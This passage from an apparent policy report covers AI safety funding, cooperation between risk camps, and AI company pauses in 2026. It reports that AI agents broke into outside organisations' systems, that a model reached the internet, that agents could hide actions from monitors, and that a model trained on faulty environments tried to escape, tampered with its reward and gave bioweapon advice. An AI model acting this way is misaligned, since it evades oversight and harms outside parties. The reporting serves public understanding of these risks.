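| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving alignment a tiny share of its computing power by the end. If it had promised a fixed share of each year's total and published the figures, the promise would have been easier to check, and alignment's computing power would have grown with the total.

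Another figure of 20 per cent appeared in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the break-in at Hugging Face by the company's own agents, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity, had made stronger safeguards more urgent. The new controls include AI models that monitor other models during training and testing. They add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for some parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says the increase applies to the work the monitoring covers.

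If OpenAI applied that surcharge to all its training and had no spare hardware, it could train about a sixth less. Safety would then take compute from capabilities, the reverse of what Leike described. But monitoring today's models is not the research into superintelligence that OpenAI promised in 2023 to support. In an interview quoted by the blogger thezvi, Altman said OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to both alignment research and monitoring, but in the quoted remarks he didn't say how much went to each.

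### Political time

A legislature's time is more nearly fixed than the supply of money or computing power, but AI's share of that time can grow. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that existential risk was discussed in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023. Britain then held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The same paper quotes a *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop discussing AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". But Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue AI can draw policymakers' attention to AI safety in general. If a parliament alarmed about extinction spends a month on AI that it would have spent on farming, both camps may get more time.

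Loi and colleagues worry about who gets access to lawmakers. Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people concerned with long-term risk had access to an important office, but not that the fellow changed any law or that a bill on bias or privacy failed as a result.

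The opposite complaint is that governments turned away from existential risk once they became more interested in AI's benefits. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that international AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. The summit's name also changed, from AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to AI Action Summit in Paris. It is less clear whether talk of benefits caused the shift. Brookings welcomed the shift for a reason other than AI's benefits, arguing that limited resources should go to more urgent harms.

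That advice assumed there was plenty of time. Brookings wrote in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. Even if that estimate is too high, governments now have less reason to leave the subject for later.

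### Work that serves more than one goal

Some safety work also makes AI more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, and companies used it to turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. According to Krakovna, interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, matters for both present and future systems, as does work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model.

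Companies have a commercial reason to fix faults their customers notice, but a much weaker one to prepare for faults that appear only in superintelligence. In a 2023 announcement, OpenAI said that human feedback works only while people can judge a model's answers, and that people won't be able to supervise systems much more intelligent than themselves. A method that improves today's products can therefore still fail on superintelligence, when human survival depends on it.

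Anthropic's repairs to its training in 2026 may have served both goals. Its models learn by practising tasks in environments that reward success. If a model can earn the reward by cheating, training teaches it to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking. In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and put the flagged ones back only after fixing them.

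To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment is good evidence that faulty tasks can make a model dangerous. It is reasonable to infer that repairing them also makes a model more capable, since a model that learns to fool a test may not learn the skill being tested, but Anthropic's post does not measure that gain.

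The repairs still took time and people. By spring Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, and staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A company can therefore be tempted to skip a repair when a competitor is about to release a new model, even if the repair would benefit the company in the long run.

Safety training can also set back both goals if it rewards the wrong thing. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training after its model began gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty, partly by adding too many disclaimers. If the company had kept that training, users would probably have got more cluttered answers from a model that had learned to score well instead of being honest.

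Laws can serve both camps too. California requires AI systems to identify themselves, which helps protect people from scams today and could make it harder for more capable systems to manipulate them later. Richards and colleagues suggest that everyone could agree to keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command. A simple, flawed system could cause a disaster there as easily as a superintelligent one, so people can support this rule without agreeing on how capable AI will become.

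### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas turn this into a general strategy in *Bridging the gap*. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without resolving their disagreement about the reasons. It suits cases where people must act soon and are unlikely to settle the deeper dispute in time. One precedent they cite is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies could support.

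Stix and Maas argue that divided experts have less influence. In 2003 Drexler, then known for his work on nanotechnology, had a public dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley that reduced the field to a caricature. Stix and Maas think the nanotechnology community missed a chance to promote responsible development. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals, built links with policymakers and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Three or four historical cases can't show how much unity matters, since other factors also affected the outcomes. The missile treaty, for example, also suited two governments that wanted to limit an expensive arms race.

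Stix and Maas propose four areas for cooperation:

| Policy area | Reason based on present harms | Reason based on long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Care in publishing research that others could misuse | Crime, misinformation and abuse of vulnerable people | Open development of dangerous advanced AI |
| International rules on military AI | Harm from weapons already in development | Loss of control over more capable weapons |
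| Protection of public debate from AI disinformation | Voters need accurate information now | Societies need sound judgement to handle later dangers |
| Limits on surveillance and hidden persuasion | Privacy and personal freedom | Rulers could lock in their values for good |

(The reasons given for military AI are this report's own, since Stix and Maas only note that both camps already cooperate there.)

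They recognise that such agreements can be brittle. Both camps might support care in publishing AI research, then split when a government proposes to ban companies from releasing powerful models for anyone to download. People worried about monopolies might oppose the ban, while people worried about losing control of AI could see it as the purpose of the agreement. Because the camps never discussed their reasons, neither would know in advance which measures the other would refuse to support.

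Stix and Maas also call these agreements a stopgap. Agreeing on a policy too early may end a discussion that would have led both camps to a better policy. The strategy also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which not everyone accepts, and it can't settle questions on which the camps want opposite things. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years may want to halt the most powerful systems, and an agreement on disinformation is not a substitute for that.

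The worst outcome Stix and Maas describe is an agreement too vague to act on. If both camps sign a statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", each can claim success while companies carry on as before. Stix and Maas therefore recommend concrete measures, such as a certificate given only to AI products that pass named safety tests. Agreeing on the tests would be harder than signing the statement, because each camp would have to say which dangers it wanted them to catch.

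## Whether anyone can stop between stages

A staged plan works only if developers stop at the end of each stage, even when continuing would put them ahead of their rivals. Several AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, and their leaders called for the whole industry to slow down. The aftermath is the best evidence so far on whether developers can stop and for how long.

### Why each company keeps going

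Imagine two equally advanced companies, A and B. Each must decide whether to pause for safety work before building superintelligence. Finishing first is worth 100 units to a company and finishing second is worth 20, but a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If both pause, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent and each has an even chance of finishing first. If either continues, the risk is 30 per cent, because someone builds the system without the extra safety work. A company that continues alone always finishes first. With these invented numbers, the average results are:

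| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 54, B gets 54 | A gets 14, B gets 70 |
| A continues | A gets 70, B gets 14 | A gets 42, B gets 42 |

Both companies would rather pause together than race. But if B pauses, A gets 70 by continuing and 54 by pausing, and if B continues, A gets 42 by continuing and 14 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 42 each. Promising to pause doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise. This is the commitment problem, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

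A penalty for continuing could solve it. If the penalty were more than 28 units, each company would do better to pause, regardless of what the other did. A penalty between 16 and 28 would work only if each expected the other to pause, so they would also need some way to check on each other. Fear can have a similar effect. If racing carried a risk above 46 per cent, a company would no longer gain by continuing alone, and each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Amodei's personal estimate of 10 to 25 per cent would not be high enough in this example.

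Quick detection also makes cheating less attractive. If A could see within a week that B had resumed work, A could resume too, and B would gain only a week's lead.

A company that cares only about safety may still refuse to stop alone if it distrusts its rivals. A commenter on a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, illustrates this by supposing an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the technology quickly and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic stopped alone, a competitor would be more likely to build it. But every company can believe it is more careful than its rivals and use the same argument to keep going.

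### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who imposes them: a company that uses its lead over rivals to stop for a while, a government, or an international agreement. A company's pause needs no regulator, and it can outlast the lead if the danger is clear enough to persuade a rival to stop too. But Bostrom says it's unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months.

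Amodei says American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. That is far shorter than the 9.4-year wait in Bostrom's main example. It is also shorter than the 1.3-year pause Bostrom recommends once AGI exists, if the starting risk is 20 or 50 per cent. A leader might manage the first 3.6 months of a pause, when Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest.

A government moratorium covers only one country. Developers might move to places with weaker rules, or continue in secret. If the moratorium exempted national security, work would shift from civilian laboratories to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. A government could instead allow companies to proceed once they met safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but he thinks officials would struggle to write precise enough criteria.

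An international prohibition could close those gaps if inspectors were able to verify it. Otherwise, the least cooperative states would continue developing AI, and accusations of cheating could start a conflict. Such a ban might also become permanent. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal between the United States and China if their projects are almost equally advanced. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

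Any of these pauses could make later progress more sudden. If companies stopped training new models but kept buying chips and improving their methods, they could train a far more powerful system as soon as the pause ended. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rate in the image-recognition study that Aguirre cites. The same chips could then do almost 16 times as much after a three-year pause, but only about 11 per cent more after a six-week one, so this is mainly a problem for long pauses.

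People who call for a pause can also lose credibility. If they persuade companies to stop too early, the pause may seem pointless and companies may refuse to stop later, when a pause would do more good. If nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, their warnings look mistaken even if they were sound. Someone who correctly warns of a 20 per cent risk will seem wrong four times out of five. Bostrom accepts that a failed call for a pause can still do good, for instance by attracting money for safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

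### What companies stopped in 2026

All of the year's main pauses were decisions by individual companies:

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, summer | Probably break-ins by its models during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Training in other environments |
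| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | 11 days | Tests of whether agents could escape |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The model's planned public release in October | Shelved | Work on other models, including GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and sales |

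Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused this training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and expanded monitoring. The pause was over by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August, but the company's largest planned run was still on hold, and much of the work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI moved it to more secure systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company restarted the largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

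The September pause covered more work. OpenAI stopped a training run after a model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, then suspended other tool-based work on its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October after making repairs.

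Those repairs show that even a short stop can be useful, but outsiders had only OpenAI's word for most of them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Training resumed on 23 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until three weeks later, so a rival trying to match the pause could not have known from public statements at the time that it had ended.

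In late July, Anthropic revealed that three of its own models had broken into three organisations' computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. In the August post that described its security drive, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This was separate from the month in spring when it stopped changing its environments so it could repair them.

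Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the tests. It unveiled GPT-6.1 Sol soon afterwards. Holding back a release keeps a dangerous model away from the public, but the company can still use it for its own research. A staged plan that aims to stop AI from improving itself therefore has to restrict internal use too.

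### Whether any pause was planned

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents or bad test results, although the August pause was also partly planned. OpenAI had already set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and it paused partly because early evidence suggested Astra might cross it. In The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman says the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. OpenAI has since introduced a rule for stopping individual tasks. Staff are expected to pause an activity if monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

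These are useful safeguards, but they aren't stages in the sense of Ord's or ControlAI's plans. OpenAI stopped to fix particular faults and resumed when it thought it had fixed them. It didn't plan to stay at one level of capability while society adjusted or researchers solved alignment.

Anthropic's November delay comes closer to a planned stop. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. He said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic said it would extend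 the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its work is good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on 26 October, in a document for investors before it listed its shares. The blogger accepts that something was probably delayed, since a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. But the delay didn't stop Anthropic from selling new products. It released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

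The delay may also have slowed dangerous progress very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model's figure is slightly too low. Research continued during the delay, so the company could use any new improvements when pretraining started. A six-week pause in one step can therefore delay the finished system by much less than six weeks.

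Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects more from another of Anthropic's measures. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. If Anthropic kept to this throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, Lifland's model suggests that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as safety work, since a method that makes models easier to control can also make them more useful. Anthropic currently makes that decision itself.

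Earlier in the year, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This is the first of Bostrom's three kinds of pause, in which a leader gives up some of its advantage. It shows that a company can accept a real competitive loss, although Anthropic delayed releasing a model, not building the next one.

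### The pressure to continue

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). In the two-company example, the old commitment could have left Anthropic with 14 units while a less careful rival got 70. The new policy avoids that outcome, but it also removes the obligation to pause when the race is close and the temptation to skip safety work is strongest.

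In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, even as Anthropic and OpenAI were holding models back.

Investors add to the pressure, since revenue from today's models helps pay for the next ones. According to UA.News, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, so its managers now answer to public shareholders as well as pursuing its founders' stated mission. The share price rose about 7 per cent on the morning the company announced its delay, but this is weak evidence that investors approved, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

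President Trump refused to slow AI down, vowing at the end of September never to "stifle" it (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the White House's wish to stay ahead of China, along with competition and profit, among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Without the president's support, companies would have to rely mostly on promises to one another.

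Others suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals for regulation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the firms they are supposed to restrain. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and risk assessments, but businesses with many small custom models cannot. This is a reasonable objection to requiring the same paperwork from everyone, but it applies much less to a speed limit on the most advanced models, which would mainly restrict the few companies able to build them.

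Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raises a harder problem in Freedom Bunker's article. A regulator able to stop AI development would have enormous power, and he says Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. A court could review their decisions, and Amodei asks for a defined procedure to prevent secret or arbitrary ones. But courts are slow, and officials might have to decide within days whether to stop a training run.

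### The calls to slow down together

In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked for help with the commitment problem. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to control it, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it does not call for a pause.

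Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of development together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to letting in the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

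Embedded evaluators could help solve the commitment problem by letting each company know whether the others had stopped. To confirm a delay, they would need to see the training schedule. So far, they have less access than the companies promised. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

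At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Companies that already wanted to be careful can use it to compare practices, but each company in the two-company example would still have the same reason to cheat.

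After Trump met President Xi, the United States also announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents to China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The channel could prevent one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But neither government agreed to limit AI development, so the deal falls far short of Bostrom's mutual suspension of training runs.

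By the end of November, company leaders were asking for laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes required risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and government power to set the pace of frontier AI development. His main limit on speed is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future models. The wait, which an official agency could extend, would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next.

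Lifland's model predicts that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they generously assume that the rule applies to every small improvement. The effect would be larger than anything Anthropic has achieved alone, but small compared with the years of delay many safety researchers want.

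On the same day, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. This is the clearest staged plan from a leading developer, and it is stricter than Altman's earlier suggestion that companies solve alignment first and then spread superintelligence widely. But the companies would need to agree on how to measure intelligence beyond the human level and who decides whether a safeguard works.

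Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. But Axios reported, in an article reprinted by Ya Libnan in early December, that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Many OpenAI and Anthropic employees reportedly believed that their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

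### Whether pauses backfire

Supporters of a pause reply that most of the side effects Bostrom lists come from pauses that fail. If companies move to another country or governments run secret projects, development has not stopped. If chips and methods keep improving, the pause does not cover enough. A well-designed agreement would restrict improvements in chips and methods too, and would end only when there was broad consensus that it was safe to continue or that the risk was worth taking.

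Government attempts to pause AI development may fail. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and a successful pause would lower it to 10 per cent, while a failed attempt would raise it to 22 per cent by driving work into secret projects. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is better than one in six. If failure would instead raise the risk to 30 per cent, the chance of success must be better than one in two. People who agree on what a successful pause would achieve may therefore still disagree about attempting one, because they differ on how much a failed attempt would raise the risk.

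Supporters also deny that a pause now would come too early. They accept that a halt in 2023 might have looked pointless afterwards, but by 2026 AI agents had broken into real organisations, and companies were using AI for much of their own research. The incidents make a convincing case that a pause would now be credible to the public. It is less clear that 2026 was also the most useful time to pause, because Bostrom expects extra time to help safety research most once AGI exists.

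They respond to the fear of economic damage by arguing that the world economy was growing before anyone had advanced AI, and that people could keep using existing systems. That is probably right about ordinary economic activity. But a sudden halt could still hurt investors and suppliers, because the largest technology companies have invested heavily in the expectation of more powerful AI. A gradual or limited slowdown would give them more time to adjust.

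Competition with China is the hardest objection to stopping between stages. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland disagrees. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down only in America can't be enough.

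Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. A three-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of a lead of 6 to 12 months. That is a large share, but it leaves time to resume if the talks fail. The plan's weak point is deciding when the talks have failed, because Chinese negotiators could prolong them while their own developers caught up.

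thezvi thinks America's lead gives it more room than Amodei allows, and suggests a question that would make the disagreement clearer: would Amodei want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it? If he would, his main objection is the commitment problem, and better inspection could change his mind. If he wouldn't, he must think that the benefits of continuing outweigh the remaining danger even when nobody is racing.
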